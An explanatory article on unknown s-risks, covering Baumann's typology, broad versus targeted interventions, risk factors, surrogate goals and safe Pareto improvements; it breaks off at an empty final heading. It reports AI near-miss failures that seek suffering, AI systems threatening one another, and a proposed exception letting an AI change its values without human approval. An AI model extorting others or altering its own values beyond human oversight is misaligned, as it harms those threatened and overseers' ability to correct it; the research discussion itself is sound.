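# Unknown s-risks: unforeseen ways astronomical suffering could come about

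## What s-risks are, and why many may be unforeseen

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Tobias Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) takes this definition from an earlier essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor. Baumann, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), has written much of the work on s-risks. The idea arose among researchers concerned with the very long-term future, where human extinction is the more familiar worry. Two developments could make suffering on such a scale possible. Settling space could put sentient beings on planets throughout the galaxy, and artificial sentience, if it can exist, could let someone create suffering minds cheaply and in large numbers.

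Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, reserves the term for suffering several orders of magnitude greater than what exists today. Factory farming, however bad, does not qualify because it is part of what exists today. Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, a review of Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst*, calls the definition too restrictive, since it is hard to say at what point a bad future becomes an s-risk, and would count any scenario with substantial suffering. Rozas also finds it odd that the definition can make a happy future a serious s-risk. If an enormous future population had wonderful lives apart from a few minutes of mild discomfort each, the discomfort would still add up to an astronomical total. Estimates of how likely s-risks are depend on which definition is used.

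### Three types, each with an unknown version

Baumann sorts s-risk scenarios by the mechanism behind the suffering. In an incidental s-risk, the suffering is a by-product of an agent pursuing another goal. The efficient way to reach that goal hurts a great many beings, and the agent either does not care or is unwilling to use a less harmful but less efficient method. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example. Baumann also imagines an advanced AI system that runs many simulations to learn about human psychology or to predict what other agents will do. If the simulated minds can suffer, this research could cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

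In an agential s-risk, someone wants the harm to happen. The motive may be sadism, hatred of an out-group or revenge. It may also be strategic, as when one side in an escalating conflict threatens to bring about the worst outcome it can to force the other to yield. The two sides in such a conflict could be AI systems.

Natural s-risks involve no powerful agents. The standard example is wild animal suffering on many planets. If an AI or a human civilisation spread wildlife to those planets, the suffering would be an incidental s-risk instead. Baumann worries less about natural s-risks than about the other kinds, partly because nobody has observed life beyond Earth.

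Baumann also divides s-risks into known and unknown. A known s-risk is a scenario that people can already conceive of, while an unknown one would arise through a scenario that nobody has thought of, or that nobody alive could understand. Incidental, deliberate and natural s-risks can all be unknown. A mechanism no one anticipated might cause large amounts of incidental suffering. Future agents might deliberately cause harm for reasons no one has yet had. Or people might discover that the universe already contains natural suffering on an astronomical scale. He concedes that "risk" is a slightly inaccurate word for this last possibility, since the suffering would already exist.

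Every s-risk seems to involve harm that is intended, harm that is a by-product of something else, or harm that no agent causes. An unknown s-risk would therefore probably belong to one of these familiar types, even if nobody foresaw how it would come about. People can still work against cruelty or indifference without knowing which technology will allow either to cause astronomical suffering.

### Broad and targeted interventions

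The terms for that choice come from the philosopher Nick Beckstead. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead 2013) contrasts broad attempts to influence the far future, which rely on unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects, with targeted attempts, which aim at more specific effects. Beckstead treats the distinction as a spectrum. Improving education for talented young people is very broad, preventing an asteroid from hitting the Earth is very targeted, and teaching children to be good stewards of the future lies somewhere between.

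The distinction conflates two properties that *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates: the number of causal steps between an action and its effect, and the number of separate causal paths connecting them. For unknown s-risks, the number of paths matters more. A broad intervention, in this sense, affects many paths at once, including unforeseen ones, while a targeted intervention blocks one specified path. Beckstead came close to this usage in a talk of the same year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, which contrasted work on specific pivotal challenges with work on humanity's capacity to handle a broad range of them.

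Beckstead's best-known example, quoted in the Forum entry, is someone in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and wants people in the future to communicate well over long distances. Designing telephones would be pointless, but becoming a teacher or defending science against its political and religious enemies might do some good. In the same entry, the philosopher Toby Ord replies that comparisons with earlier centuries may mislead. Most of today's existential risk comes from technologies that have appeared only since about the middle of the twentieth century, so targeted work can now address specific, known dangers. Ord adds that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more money than targeted work. How well Beckstead's example applies to s-risks today depends on how much of the danger is still unforeseen.

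### The evidence that known scenarios are a small part

Baumann warns that his examples are informed guesses and writes that all of them together "might still account for only a small fraction of s-risks". He doesn't estimate the fraction or say whether he means a fraction of the number of scenarios, of their total probability or of the suffering to expect from them. These could differ a great deal, because a thousand unimagined scenarios could matter less than one that people have already described.

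His first argument is historical: a scholar in the Middle Ages could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb, and people today may be just as unable to anticipate the technologies that will matter most. But people imagined nuclear weapons well before 1945. H. G. Wells described wars with radioactive bombs in 1914, according to *S-risks*, a script by Allen Liu and colleagues for the video channel Rational Animations. *Don't Worry*, a blog post on early fears about fission, dates the idea that a nuclear chain reaction could blow up the world to the first years of the twentieth century. Wells could guess at the bomb because he knew some of the physics that the medieval scholar lacked. The analogy is therefore strong if the decisive technologies are centuries away, but much weaker if they are decades away.

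Writers on existential risk often cite more recent failures of foresight, which look like better evidence. But cases like Enrico Fermi's support humility about probabilities much more than they support the existence of dangers that nobody has conceived of. Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" four years before overseeing the first one, so he had conceived of it but misjudged its chances. *Failures in technology forecasting* (Aird, 2020) re-examined four such stories and found them less clear-cut than their reputation. Fermi, for example, said ten per cent when someone asked him for a number. Four cases are also a tiny and possibly unrepresentative sample of all technology predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the comments that even hand-picked cases set a minimum, which seems right. If nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are two of the hundred most important inventions,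 then at least two per cent of important inventions took almost the whole world by surprise.

Baumann's second reason is availability bias, the tendency to treat an example that comes easily to mind as more typical than it is. Someone who has read a vivid account of suffering simulations tends to picture s-risks as that sort of thing, even if the real danger has many scattered sources. To counter this, Baumann sketches many scenarios briefly. The bias is a good reason to distrust a feeling that the known list is nearly complete, but it can't be used to estimate how much is missing.

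He also points to the lack of feedback. No s-risk has come about, and many of the scenarios have no close precedent, so researchers cannot check their guesses against results. Nobody can therefore show whether the known scenarios include most of the possible s-risks.

### What the study of existential risk adds

There is more historical evidence for a similar argument about existential risks, which are threats to humanity's long-term potential, including extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord imagines asking the scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the coming century. They would have missed most of the ones that now cause concern. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, scientists began to discuss the risks of artificial intelligence seriously only in the 1950s, and genetic engineering arrived in the 1960s. Nobody worked out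 that a nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter until nearly forty years after the first atomic bombs.

Ord's probabilities for the next hundred years tend to be higher for risks that were discovered later: about 1 in 1,000,000 for an asteroid or comet, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for unaligned AI. If this trend continues, the worst risks may be ones no one has thought of yet.

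A less alarming reading of the same numbers is that new risks may look large because they are new. Asteroids could seem a very plausible way to go extinct until one considers that humanity has lasted about 200,000 years without a fatal impact. A technology that has yet to arrive has no such record to lower its estimate. If so, the next discovery will look frightening too, and the estimate of its risk will fall as people learn about it. AI may also break the pattern. If control of the future passes to AI systems, or if a well-behaved AI removes most other dangers, later inventions may matter less than the trend implies.

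Ord put the risk from unforeseen human-made causes at about 1 in 30 over the century. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found this surprisingly high, at roughly 33 times Ord's figure for nuclear war or for climate change. Ord said that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range here of about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. *The Precipice* puts the total risk at one in six. *Critical review of The Precipice* attributes roughly ten percentage points of that to AI and another three to engineered pandemics. Unforeseen risks make up about a fifth of the total. That is a large share for risks nobody can name, but known risks still make up the other four-fifths, the reverse of the proportion that Baumann thinks possible for s-risks.

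An earlier estimate shows how much such shares can depend on the figure for AI. In a 2015 report on risks to civilisation, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave "unknown consequences" a 0.1% chance over a century, more than three times the sum of their figures for every other risk except AI. They gave AI a range from 0 to 10%. Unknown consequences make up about three-quarters of the total if the figure for AI is 0%, and about 1% if it is 10%.

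These numbers are now old. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord gave no new ones and said that none had changed very much. Ord judged that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. Ord did not revisit the unforeseen category.

Some of this also applies to s-risks. New technology expands what people can do to other beings, and nobody in 1930 would have listed the simulation of sentient minds as a hazard. Ord counts permanent dystopias as existential catastrophes, so his 1 in 30 may include a few unknown s-risks. The longer timescale also supports Baumann's view, since Ord's figure covers one century, while s-risks could arise over a much longer period, with more time for inventions that nobody expects.

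The extrapolation does not carry over to s-risks, because it rests on a sequence of dated discoveries and s-risks have none. A handful of people have written down most of the known scenarios in recent years, which is too short a record to show a trend. *S-risks* (2022), a profile of the field by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, put the number of people working on the problem at fewer than fifty worldwide. With so few people looking, the list is probably incomplete, but some of the missing scenarios may be easy to find. If a pathway is merely unexplored, that is a reason for more research into specific scenarios.

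### Whether s-risks are too unlikely to matter

S-risks deserve attention only if they are probable enough, counting known and unknown ones together. 80,000 Hours guesses that s-risks, in the strict sense of outcomes worse than extinction, are very unlikely and much less likely than human extinction, which is part of its reason for concentrating on extinction. On a looser definition, it thinks some future suffering is very likely, possibly vastly more than Earth has seen, simply because there may be so many more individuals. Rozas's happy population with its few bad minutes would meet only the looser definition. The Center on Long-Term Risk works on s-risks from AI, and even its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says that the worst of them seem much less likely than extinction.

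If s-risks are very unlikely, prioritising them can resemble giving in to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises Pascal an infinite sum tomorrow in return for 100 dollars today. As long as Pascal gives the promise any chance of being true, the expected gain favours paying, yet paying seems absurd. One solution is to ignore extremely small probabilities, and a sceptic could then dismiss s-risks for the same reason. Rozas makes a version of this objection to Baumann, arguing that simple expected-value reasoning would make an s-risk the top priority at any probability above zero, provided it were bad enough.

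*Non-Negligible*, by the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), accepts that some probabilities may be small enough to ignore but argues that those of s-risks are not. Its main argument is that s-risks are disjunctive, meaning that many independent pathways could lead to astronomical suffering. Even if digital minds turned out to be impossible, industrial animal exploitation or authoritarian control could still lead to it. Humanity has to avoid every pathway to avoid an s-risk. CRS adds that some pathways are "unknown unknown" because they depend on technologies that do not exist yet.

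Several small risks can add up to one worth taking seriously. If there are ten independent pathways to astronomical suffering, each with a probability of 0.1%, the chance that at least one of them occurs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or just under 1%.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that the pathways are independent. Suppose instead that all ten need some common condition that has a 1% chance of arising, and that each pathway has a 10% chance once it does. Each pathway still has an overall probability of 0.1%, but the chance of at least one occurring falls to about 0.65%. If the condition has only a 0.2% chance of arising and each pathway then has a 50% chance, the chance of at least one is about 0.2%. If the ten always occur together or not at all, it is 0.1%, the same as for a single pathway.

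The known scenarios seem to share conditions. Most need space settlement or artificial sentience to reach astronomical size, so if neither ever comes, most of them fail together. CRS names technology and population growth as the two variables that worry it most. The scenarios are presumably neither fully independent nor fully dependent on one another, but no one has worked out how closely they are linked.

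Adding pathways also can't raise a tiny probability very far. Ten pathways at one in a billion each add up to at most one in a hundred million, which many people would still treat as a case of Pascal's mugging. A single pathway at 0.1% would already be too probable to count as one. Whether the comparison holds therefore depends mostly on how probable the individual pathways are. CRS's second argument, that tyranny, indifference and nature have all produced mass suffering before, bears on those probabilities. According to Rozas, Baumann puts the overall probability of an s-risk at no less than 0.1%. That is far too high for Pascal's mugging, and it is compatible with the view of 80,000 Hours that extinction is much more likely.

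Unknown pathways are hard to include in this calculation because nobody knows how many there are, how probable each is or what they share with the known ones. Counting pathways is unreliable even when they are known, since a writer can split one into five without making suffering any more likely. A person can reserve some probability for everything nobody has thought of, as Ord did with 1 in 30, but that number is a judgement about the limits of human foresight. CRS admits that it cannot calculate a precise probability for s-risks as a whole.

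## Baumann's case for broad interventions

Baumann developed his case for broad interventions in several essays, an interview and the third part of *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), which covers risk factors, moral advocacy, politics and emerging technologies. Together they form a five-step argument.

1. S-risks could come about in many ways, most of which nobody has foreseen. Baumann states this, cautiously in his typology and more firmly on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering*, where he says that most s-risks are probably "unknown unknowns".
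2. Some conditions make many of the known s-risks more likely or more severe. Baumann states this too.
3. The same conditions would make unforeseen s-risks more likely or more severe. Baumann does not spell this out, but the argument needs it.
4. People can recognise some of these conditions now and change them in ways that last. Baumann says that people can recognise and influence them. That the changes will last is a further assumption.
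5. Work on these conditions therefore reduces s-risks without anyone having to predict the pathway. Baumann comes close to stating this in *How can we reduce s-risks?* (2021), which recommends putting society in as good a position as possible to meet future challenges because people can see so little of the future.

The conclusion is modest. Broad work could help without helping as much as targeted work would, and Baumann recommends some of both.

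The unstated assumption about unforeseen s-risks is reasonable, since most of them would probably still involve cruelty or indifference. The assumption about lasting change is weaker. On the podcast, Baumann grants that later decision-makers may undo whatever people achieve now, unless there is a lock-in, an event after which values or power structures persist for a very long time. He replies that Enlightenment philosophers who wrote about democracy and the rule of law had a lasting and arguably predictable influence, but he chose this example already knowing that their influence had lasted.

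### Risk factors

In earlier work, Baumann compared risk factors for s-risks to risk factors for illness. Poor diet and lack of exercise raise the risk of many illnesses, so a doctor can recommend exercise without a diagnosis. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, repeats this analogy and adds one from Magnus Vinding, also of CRS, that people can keep their distance from a danger zone without knowing exactly what it looks like. They do need to know roughly which direction it is in. Doctors know that exercise helps because researchers have followed large numbers of people and counted who fell ill. Nobody has observed an s-risk, so the list of risk factors is based on imagined scenarios and smaller atrocities from history.

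Baumann published one such list, *Risk factors for s-risks*, on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2019. The factors he lists are advanced technology, a lack of prevention efforts, inadequate security and law enforcement, and polarised values. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) surveys the later literature and lists technology, lack of prevention, conflict and malevolent actors. Conflict and malevolent actors largely overlap with Baumann's factors of weak security and polarisation.

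Advanced technology, including the means to settle space, is the simplest factor, because it makes suffering on such a scale possible. Knutsson traces the danger to the more basic ability to bring vast numbers of new beings into existence, which most unforeseen pathways would presumably need as much as the familiar ones do. Baumann also adapts an image from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares inventing new technologies to drawing balls from an urn that contains a few black ones, which stand for technologies that make mass destruction easy. In Baumann's version, the black balls are technologies that would make suffering easy to create or give someone a new reason to create it.

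Baumann does not prioritise attempts to halt technological progress, because he considers them too difficult or too likely to backfire. He also points out that technology can reduce suffering. He thinks the order in which inventions arrive matters less for s-risks than for extinction risks. If a civilisation eventually develops every possible technology, most of the suffering would depend on how it behaves after that. In practice, technological progress therefore mainly makes the other factors more important.

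According to the 2019 essay, prevention can fail in three ways. People may not know about a risk in time, since societies usually deal with dangers as they arise, and it may be too late to prevent some s-risks once the suffering starts. They may know but skimp on safety for fear that a rival will overtake them. Or they may know and not care, particularly if the victims are animals or artificial minds. A society without these failings would have a better chance against a danger that nobody had predicted, because people would be watching for it and willing to make sacrifices to stop it. How much better would depend on the warning, and general readiness would achieve little against an unforeseen s-risk that gave none.

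Conflict and hostility make it harder to agree on anything, including measures against suffering that require little sacrifice and that every side could accept. They also give people reasons to threaten one another. If two hostile powers acquired a technology no one has thought of yet, each might look for ways to threaten the other with it, and neither would readily accept limits on it. War also tends to strengthen sadism, tribal feeling and the desire for revenge, as Baumann observes in his typology, so a conflict can produce people who want harm for its own sake.

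Malevolent actors, in this literature, are people with strong traits of psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism or sadism. Someone who wants to cause suffering has a motive to find new ways of doing it, so malevolence could create new pathways to s-risks as well as make existing ones worse. The 2019 essay concentrates on whether society can stop such people. It also discusses security, where the risk factor is harder to recognise. Baumann suspects that strong defences may be a greater danger for s-risks than weapons favouring the attacker, which are commonly feared because they tempt each side to strike first. If the distance between galaxies made invasion impossible, rulers could do what they liked to the beings in their own territory, and nobody could deter them. Better protection against attack might therefore reduce the risk of war while increasing the risk of astronomical suffering.

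### How the factors compound

Baumann worries most about worlds that combine several risk factors. He guesses that a world with all four would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one, because good conditions elsewhere can partly make up for a single bad one. Suppose technology is advanced and few people care about preventing suffering, but politics still produces fair compromises between different values. Those few could then win cheap measures against suffering, much as better stunning methods spare animals some pain at slaughter. A world with polarised values might also escape the worst outcomes if it still enforced a basic rule against deliberate harm and threats.

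An invented example makes it easier to see what this implies. Take two independent risk factors, say hostility between great powers and malevolent leadership, each present with probability 1/2. The chance of an s-risk is 0% with neither factor, 1% with one and 6% with both. Exactly one factor is present half the time and both are present a quarter of the time, so the overall chance is

½ × 1% + ¼ × 6% = 2%.

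Now suppose that a broad programme cuts the probability of hostility from 50% to 49%. The chance of an s-risk averages 3.5% with hostility and 0.5% without it, a difference of three percentage points. The programme therefore lowers the overall chance by a hundredth of that, or 0.03 points, from 2% to 1.97%. A targeted project working on one pathway that carries a tenth of the total risk, or 0.2 points, would have to remove 15% of that pathway's risk to match the broad programme.

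Whether the broad programme or the targeted project is better depends on how far the programme can shift the factor and how much the factor matters, compared with how much risk the pathway carries and how much of it the project can remove. Broad work looks better if Baumann is right that the known scenarios are a small part of the total risk. A pathway with a hundredth of the risk carries only 0.02 percentage points, so a project that closed it completely would still achieve less than the broad programme. But reducing the chance of hostility between great powers by a whole percentage point would be an extraordinary achievement for a small group of people. If they managed a tenth of a point, the targeted project would need to remove only 1.5% of its original pathway's risk to do as well.

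The 1% and 6% in the example include risk from unforeseen pathways, so they rely on Baumann's unstated assumption that hostility worsens those pathways too. If hostility worsened only the known pathways, and those accounted for a tenth of the risk, the programme would do roughly a tenth as much good.

Because the factors compound, the value of reducing one depends on the other. The same small cut in hostility would lower the overall chance by 0.05 percentage points if malevolent leadership were certain, but by only 0.01 if it were impossible. Ajantaival concludes from compounding that the best strategy is to hold many factors at fairly safe levels, without trying to eliminate any one of them. The example alone does not support that conclusion. Halving the probability of both factors would bring the overall chance down to 0.75%, while eliminating just one would bring it down to 0.5%. Spreading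 the effort is better only if a factor gets harder to reduce as it becomes rarer, which seems likely because hostility is not going to be eliminated entirely.

Real factors are also unlikely to be independent, because war changes people. If the two factors always occurred together, the overall chance would be 3%, and work that made the combination one percentage point less likely would lower the overall chance by 0.06 percentage points.

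A programme that instead raised the probability of hostility to 51% would increase the overall chance to 2.03%, doing as much harm as the successful programme did good. A programme with a 60% chance of lowering the probability of hostility by one point and a 40% chance of raising it by one point would reduce the overall chance by only 0.006 points in expectation, a fifth of the successful programme's reduction. People doing broad work therefore need fairly reliable judgement about whether it will help or do harm.

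### What Baumann recommends

Better values come first on Baumann's 2021 list, and according to Rozas the book gives moral advocacy more attention than political reform. Baumann regards the values of future decision-makers as arguably the most fundamental influence on how the future goes. Decision-makers who care about every being that can suffer, including animals and artificial minds, are less likely to tolerate suffering as a by-product of technology nobody can imagine today. He therefore favours moral circle expansion, which means extending moral concern to more kinds of sentient beings, though he warns that it could backfire. He also wants to develop and promote ethical views that prioritise preventing suffering.

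Baumann adds that whether advocacy is the best use of effort depends on how easily values change and whether they will eventually lock in. If values keep drifting, today's gains may fade. If lock-in is certain but far away, later advocates could do the same work with better information. Moral advocacy today therefore looks most valuable if lock-in is fairly close. He also doubts that the best way to help animals today is the best way to prevent s-risks, because that would be a remarkable coincidence.

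His political proposals aim mostly to reduce conflict. Polarisation, especially between the parties in the United States, makes compromise harder and undermines trust in public institutions. The remedies he mentions include voting reform, public service broadcasting, citizens' assemblies and compulsory voting, and Rozas reports that the book adds a gradual move from presidential to parliamentary systems. In *Common ground for longtermists*, Baumann (2020) admits that it is not clear how tractable such efforts are. The causal chain is also long. Compulsory voting, for example, would have to reduce polarisation, and the calmer politics would have to last long enough to influence whoever controls a technology that may be centuries away.

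Keeping malevolent people from power is more directly connected to the harm. Past totalitarian regimes were local and temporary, but a dictator with global control and much better technology might make a regime permanent. Baumann and David Althaus have written together about reducing the influence of malevolent people. Possible measures include political safeguards against their rise and, more controversially, genetic selection against malevolent traits. Baumann thinks this work is more robust, and more likely to gain wide acceptance, than other attempts to improve human morality by such means.

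He also wants to strengthen the law. Societies already deter extortion by banning it and enforcing the ban, so he wants legal research on how similar rules could bind nations, multinational companies and new kinds of actors, even where ordinary law might break down. He wants a coherent system of space governance before large-scale settlement becomes feasible, because unclear rules make conflict more likely. These proposals are narrower than work on values, since a law against threats addresses a mechanism that people already understand, and space governance matters little if people stay on Earth. But a law against threats could still apply to threats made with any technology. Ideally, Baumann would also like future technology to be distributed so that no single actor could cause an s-risk, although he finds it hard to see concrete ways of doing this.

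People with other aims also have reasons to support much of this work. Great-power war makes both extinction and s-risks more likely, and a stable global dictatorship would be terrible on almost any view. Broad interventions can therefore attract allies, and they keep some of their value even if s-risks turn out to be negligible. But Ord's point that broad work already gets far more money than targeted work applies here too, so one more person working on polarisation may add very little.

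### Knutsson's argument from the ethics of risk

Knutsson reaches similar priorities from the ethics of imposing risk on others, without relying on utilitarianism or any other general theory. Knutsson argues that exposing people to extreme harm is especially hard to justify if they have not consented and someone else would benefit, and harder still if the benefit does not relieve anything bad. A driver may be justified in slightly raising the risk to pedestrians to get an injured person to hospital, but not to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson therefore looks for measures that reduce one kind of disaster without making another more likely, and concludes that moral improvement and preventing conflicts "may be robustly beneficial".

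Knutsson would encourage traits such as compassion, a sense of fairness, caution and contentment. Contented people may feel less need to create ever more beings and ever more intense pleasure. To prevent conflict, Knutsson suggests helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences. This would relieve suffering now and might make future wars less rewarding for aggressors. But it could also prolong a war or draw in other powers, and the paper contains no evidence about which effect is more common.

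The paper is also not independent confirmation of Baumann's view, since Knutsson is affiliated with CRS as well as Stockholm University and thanks Baumann for comments on earlier drafts. It adds a moral reason to prefer measures that serve several aims at once, and people can accept that reason without trying to add up all future suffering. Whether those measures would also work against an unforeseen pathway is a separate, empirical question.

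### Capacity building and targeted work

Capacity building depends least on current ideas about what causes s-risks. Baumann uses the term to mean putting future people who care about suffering in a better position to reduce it, and he suggests this may be the most important thing to do now. It includes building a stable community, getting to know people in relevant positions and doing more research. He thinks it would be a mistake to focus only on convincing as many people as possible, since the community also needs good ideas and healthy social norms.

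On the podcast, Baumann presents this as his answer to the defeatist view that nobody can do anything about s-risks yet. If a dangerous technology appears in fifty years, people then will know things about it that nobody can know today. They can act on that knowledge only if the movement has survived with its aims intact and they have enough warning and influence. Baumann considers a backlash perhaps the largest risk of accidental harm. Some of the ideas sound crazy to many people, and he does not want them to become part of the culture war, so he recommends careful communication and more research instead of premature action.

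Baumann's 2021 list also includes targeted work on AI: research on bargaining to keep conflicts between AI systems from escalating, safety measures aimed at the worst outcomes, and surrogate goals, which would redirect threats towards something that matters less. He describes the research on threats and escalating conflicts as somewhat more speculative, and says advanced AI may or may not be an exceptionally important way to influence the long-term future. He adds that the most promising policies for avoiding conflicts involving AI may have little to do with AI directly, and could simply aim to improve international relations.

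## The case for working on specific AI pathways

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British charity, concentrates on AI systems that develop harmful inclinations and on failures of cooperation between AI systems. In a 2023 beginner's guide for CLR, Anthony DiGiovanni argued for such targeted work on the grounds that an intervention that changes a few things, which researchers can study closely, has fewer ways to go wrong than one that shifts the values or politics of a whole society.

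DiGiovanni still considers it unclear whether deep uncertainty favours targeted or broad work. A targeted project depends on a model of how one pathway works, and if the model leaves out something crucial, the project may achieve far less than its supporters expect. Broad work relies less on any single model. Like Beckstead, DiGiovanni treats the distinction as a spectrum. People who find the AI scenarios too speculative, and who think they can limit backfire in other ways, have reason to prefer the broad end.

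The number of things an intervention changes probably matters less than how well people understand them. Suppose a broad programme has nine independent effects of equal size, each with a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being bad. At least one effect will almost certainly be bad, but the chance that the good effects outnumber the bad ones is about 73%. A targeted project with one such effect has a 60% chance of doing good. The targeted project is safer only if close study can raise its chance of doing good above 73%, or if the broad programme's effects are so unequal that one bad effect could outweigh eight good ones.

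Some fairly targeted work also carries serious backfire risks. AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, could stop an uncontrolled system from running vast numbers of suffering simulations, but it could also give a malevolent ruler a more obedient tool. It also risks a "near miss", in which an AI almost learns to care about suffering but a small error makes it seek suffering instead of avoiding it. Most other alignment failures would not make an AI try to increase suffering, because most goals it might have are indifferent to suffering. In a harmless example of a near miss, a bug at OpenAI led a language model to maximise outputs that people rated poorly. DiGiovanni concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly good for reducing s-risks and prefers research on cooperation between AI systems, but has since argued that targeted work in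 general is not robust either.

### How broad work could backfire

Moral circle expansion might lead to more suffering if people who value the lives of animals or digital minds create many more of them, since some of those lives could be miserable. Moral circle expansion could also make a near miss worse, because an AI that had learned to care about more kinds of beings would harm more kinds of beings if its training went slightly wrong.

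Advocacy can also provoke opposing advocacy. In DiGiovanni's example, one group lobbies governments against space exploration to prevent suffering, while another lobbies in favour because it wants to build a great civilisation. If their efforts cancel out, both groups have wasted resources they could have spent on a compromise. Promoting the view that suffering matters most also risks someone adopting it crudely and taking drastic action based on a mistaken model of the world.

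Baumann had dealt with some of these worries two years earlier. He wants to avoid a backlash partly because a severe conflict involving altruistic movements could itself lead to an s-risk. He also promotes ethical views focused on suffering, partly to counter the possible downsides of a wider moral circle.

Promoting views that give priority to preventing suffering addresses the worry about creating more beings well, because people who hold them have a strong reason not to create minds that may turn out to be miserable. It is a poor answer to the near miss, however, since an AI that gives suffering great weight would be especially dangerous if an error reversed its aim. These views can also provoke opposition, as Baumann acknowledges. DiGiovanni suggests offering neglected arguments and thought experiments that open-minded people would welcome even if they reached other conclusions. That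 should reduce the risk of a backlash, but it probably also makes the advocacy slower.

### Surrogate goals

One targeted proposal, surrogate goals, deals with threats. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Caspar Oesterheld came up with the idea in unpublished work at CLR in 2016, and Baumann published the first article on it a year later and coined the term. Baumann therefore helped develop one of the field's main targeted ideas as well as the case for broad work.

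Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, explains the idea with two agents, Alice and Bob.

1. Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her.
2. Before he does so, Alice adopts a new goal: preventing the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. She makes herself care about it enough that Bob can use it to threaten her.
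3. She convinces Bob that the change is real.
4. Bob now threatens to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her.
5. Alice reacts just as she would have reacted to the death threat. If she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, the result is a harmless piece of platinum.

Suppose Alice gives in to seven threats out of ten, and Bob always carries out the other three. Without the surrogate goal, she pays in seven cases and dies in three. With it, she still pays in seven, but in the other three Bob makes a sphere instead of killing her. The surrogate goal removes the terrible outcome when bargaining fails, but it does not stop extortion, and Bob still gains resources. Few people could change their own goals like this, but developers might be able to build a surrogate goal into an AI system from the start.

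This is hard to implement. Alice's new goal must not distract her from her other goals when nobody is threatening her, which is why Baumann chose an object that hardly ever occurs. Bob must not be able to threaten both goals at once. He must also believe that Alice has made the change, but once she has, she has a reason to keep it secret. Threatening the sphere should be about as attractive to Bob as threatening her life. If it is less attractive, he may go back to death threats or punish her for the change, and if it is more attractive, she has encouraged extortion. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each threat is.

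A surrogate goal does nothing about sadism or indifference, but it could work against threats that nobody has imagined yet, because Alice doesn't need to know how Bob would hurt her. However, new technology could upset the balance between the original threat and the threat against the surrogate goal. Baumann mentions that advances in mining could make platinum spheres easy to produce. An unforeseen weapon might also make the original threat so easy to carry out that Bob returns to it.

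Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, ran the first experiments on the idea. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In each, someone makes either an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on negative advertisements about the user's business, or a surrogate threat to burn the same amount of money. A model with the surrogate goal should give in equally often to both. The team compared three main ways of achieving this:

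- a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples;
- a three-step procedure, in which the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary version, and then responded to the translation without seeing the original.

Fine-tuning matched the desired responses best. The three-step procedure did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

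These results show that a language model can treat two threats alike, at least when its only choices are to give in or refuse. The experiments included no threatener who could choose between the two threats, so they didn't test whether one would switch to the harmless threat. The models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also several generations old. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the team had to tell them not to.

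### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. In economics, a Pareto improvement leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a safe Pareto improvement as a change in how agents bargain that makes every party better off, whatever their original strategies were.

Suppose two AI systems want the same resource, and each irrevocably commits a successor to demanding 60% of it before learning what the other has done. The demands add up to 120%, so at least one must fail, and the result may be a war. If the two had agreed beforehand to simulate any war and accept the simulated result, they could have made the same demands without fighting. They would not have needed to agree on a fair share or give up bargaining power. However, a detailed enough simulation might contain minds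 that suffer, so it could cause an incidental s-risk if nobody designed it carefully.

Making conflict less damaging could also lead an agent to demand more, just as insurance can lead people to take more risks. A cautious counterpart would therefore want assurance that agreeing to the arrangement won't lead the other side to raise its demands. Researchers have not yet worked out how to provide that assurance or exactly what it must cover.

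DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default. CLR's work matters in the remaining cases, where people or early AI systems accidentally rule them out. For example, developers might adopt the seemingly sensible rule that an AI can't change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, no one would be left to approve a surrogate goal. An exception for that situation would have little downside, but someone has to think of it in time. Even for a pathway that people have studied for a decade, some dangers come from combinations of circumstances that nobody planned.

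### CLR's current research

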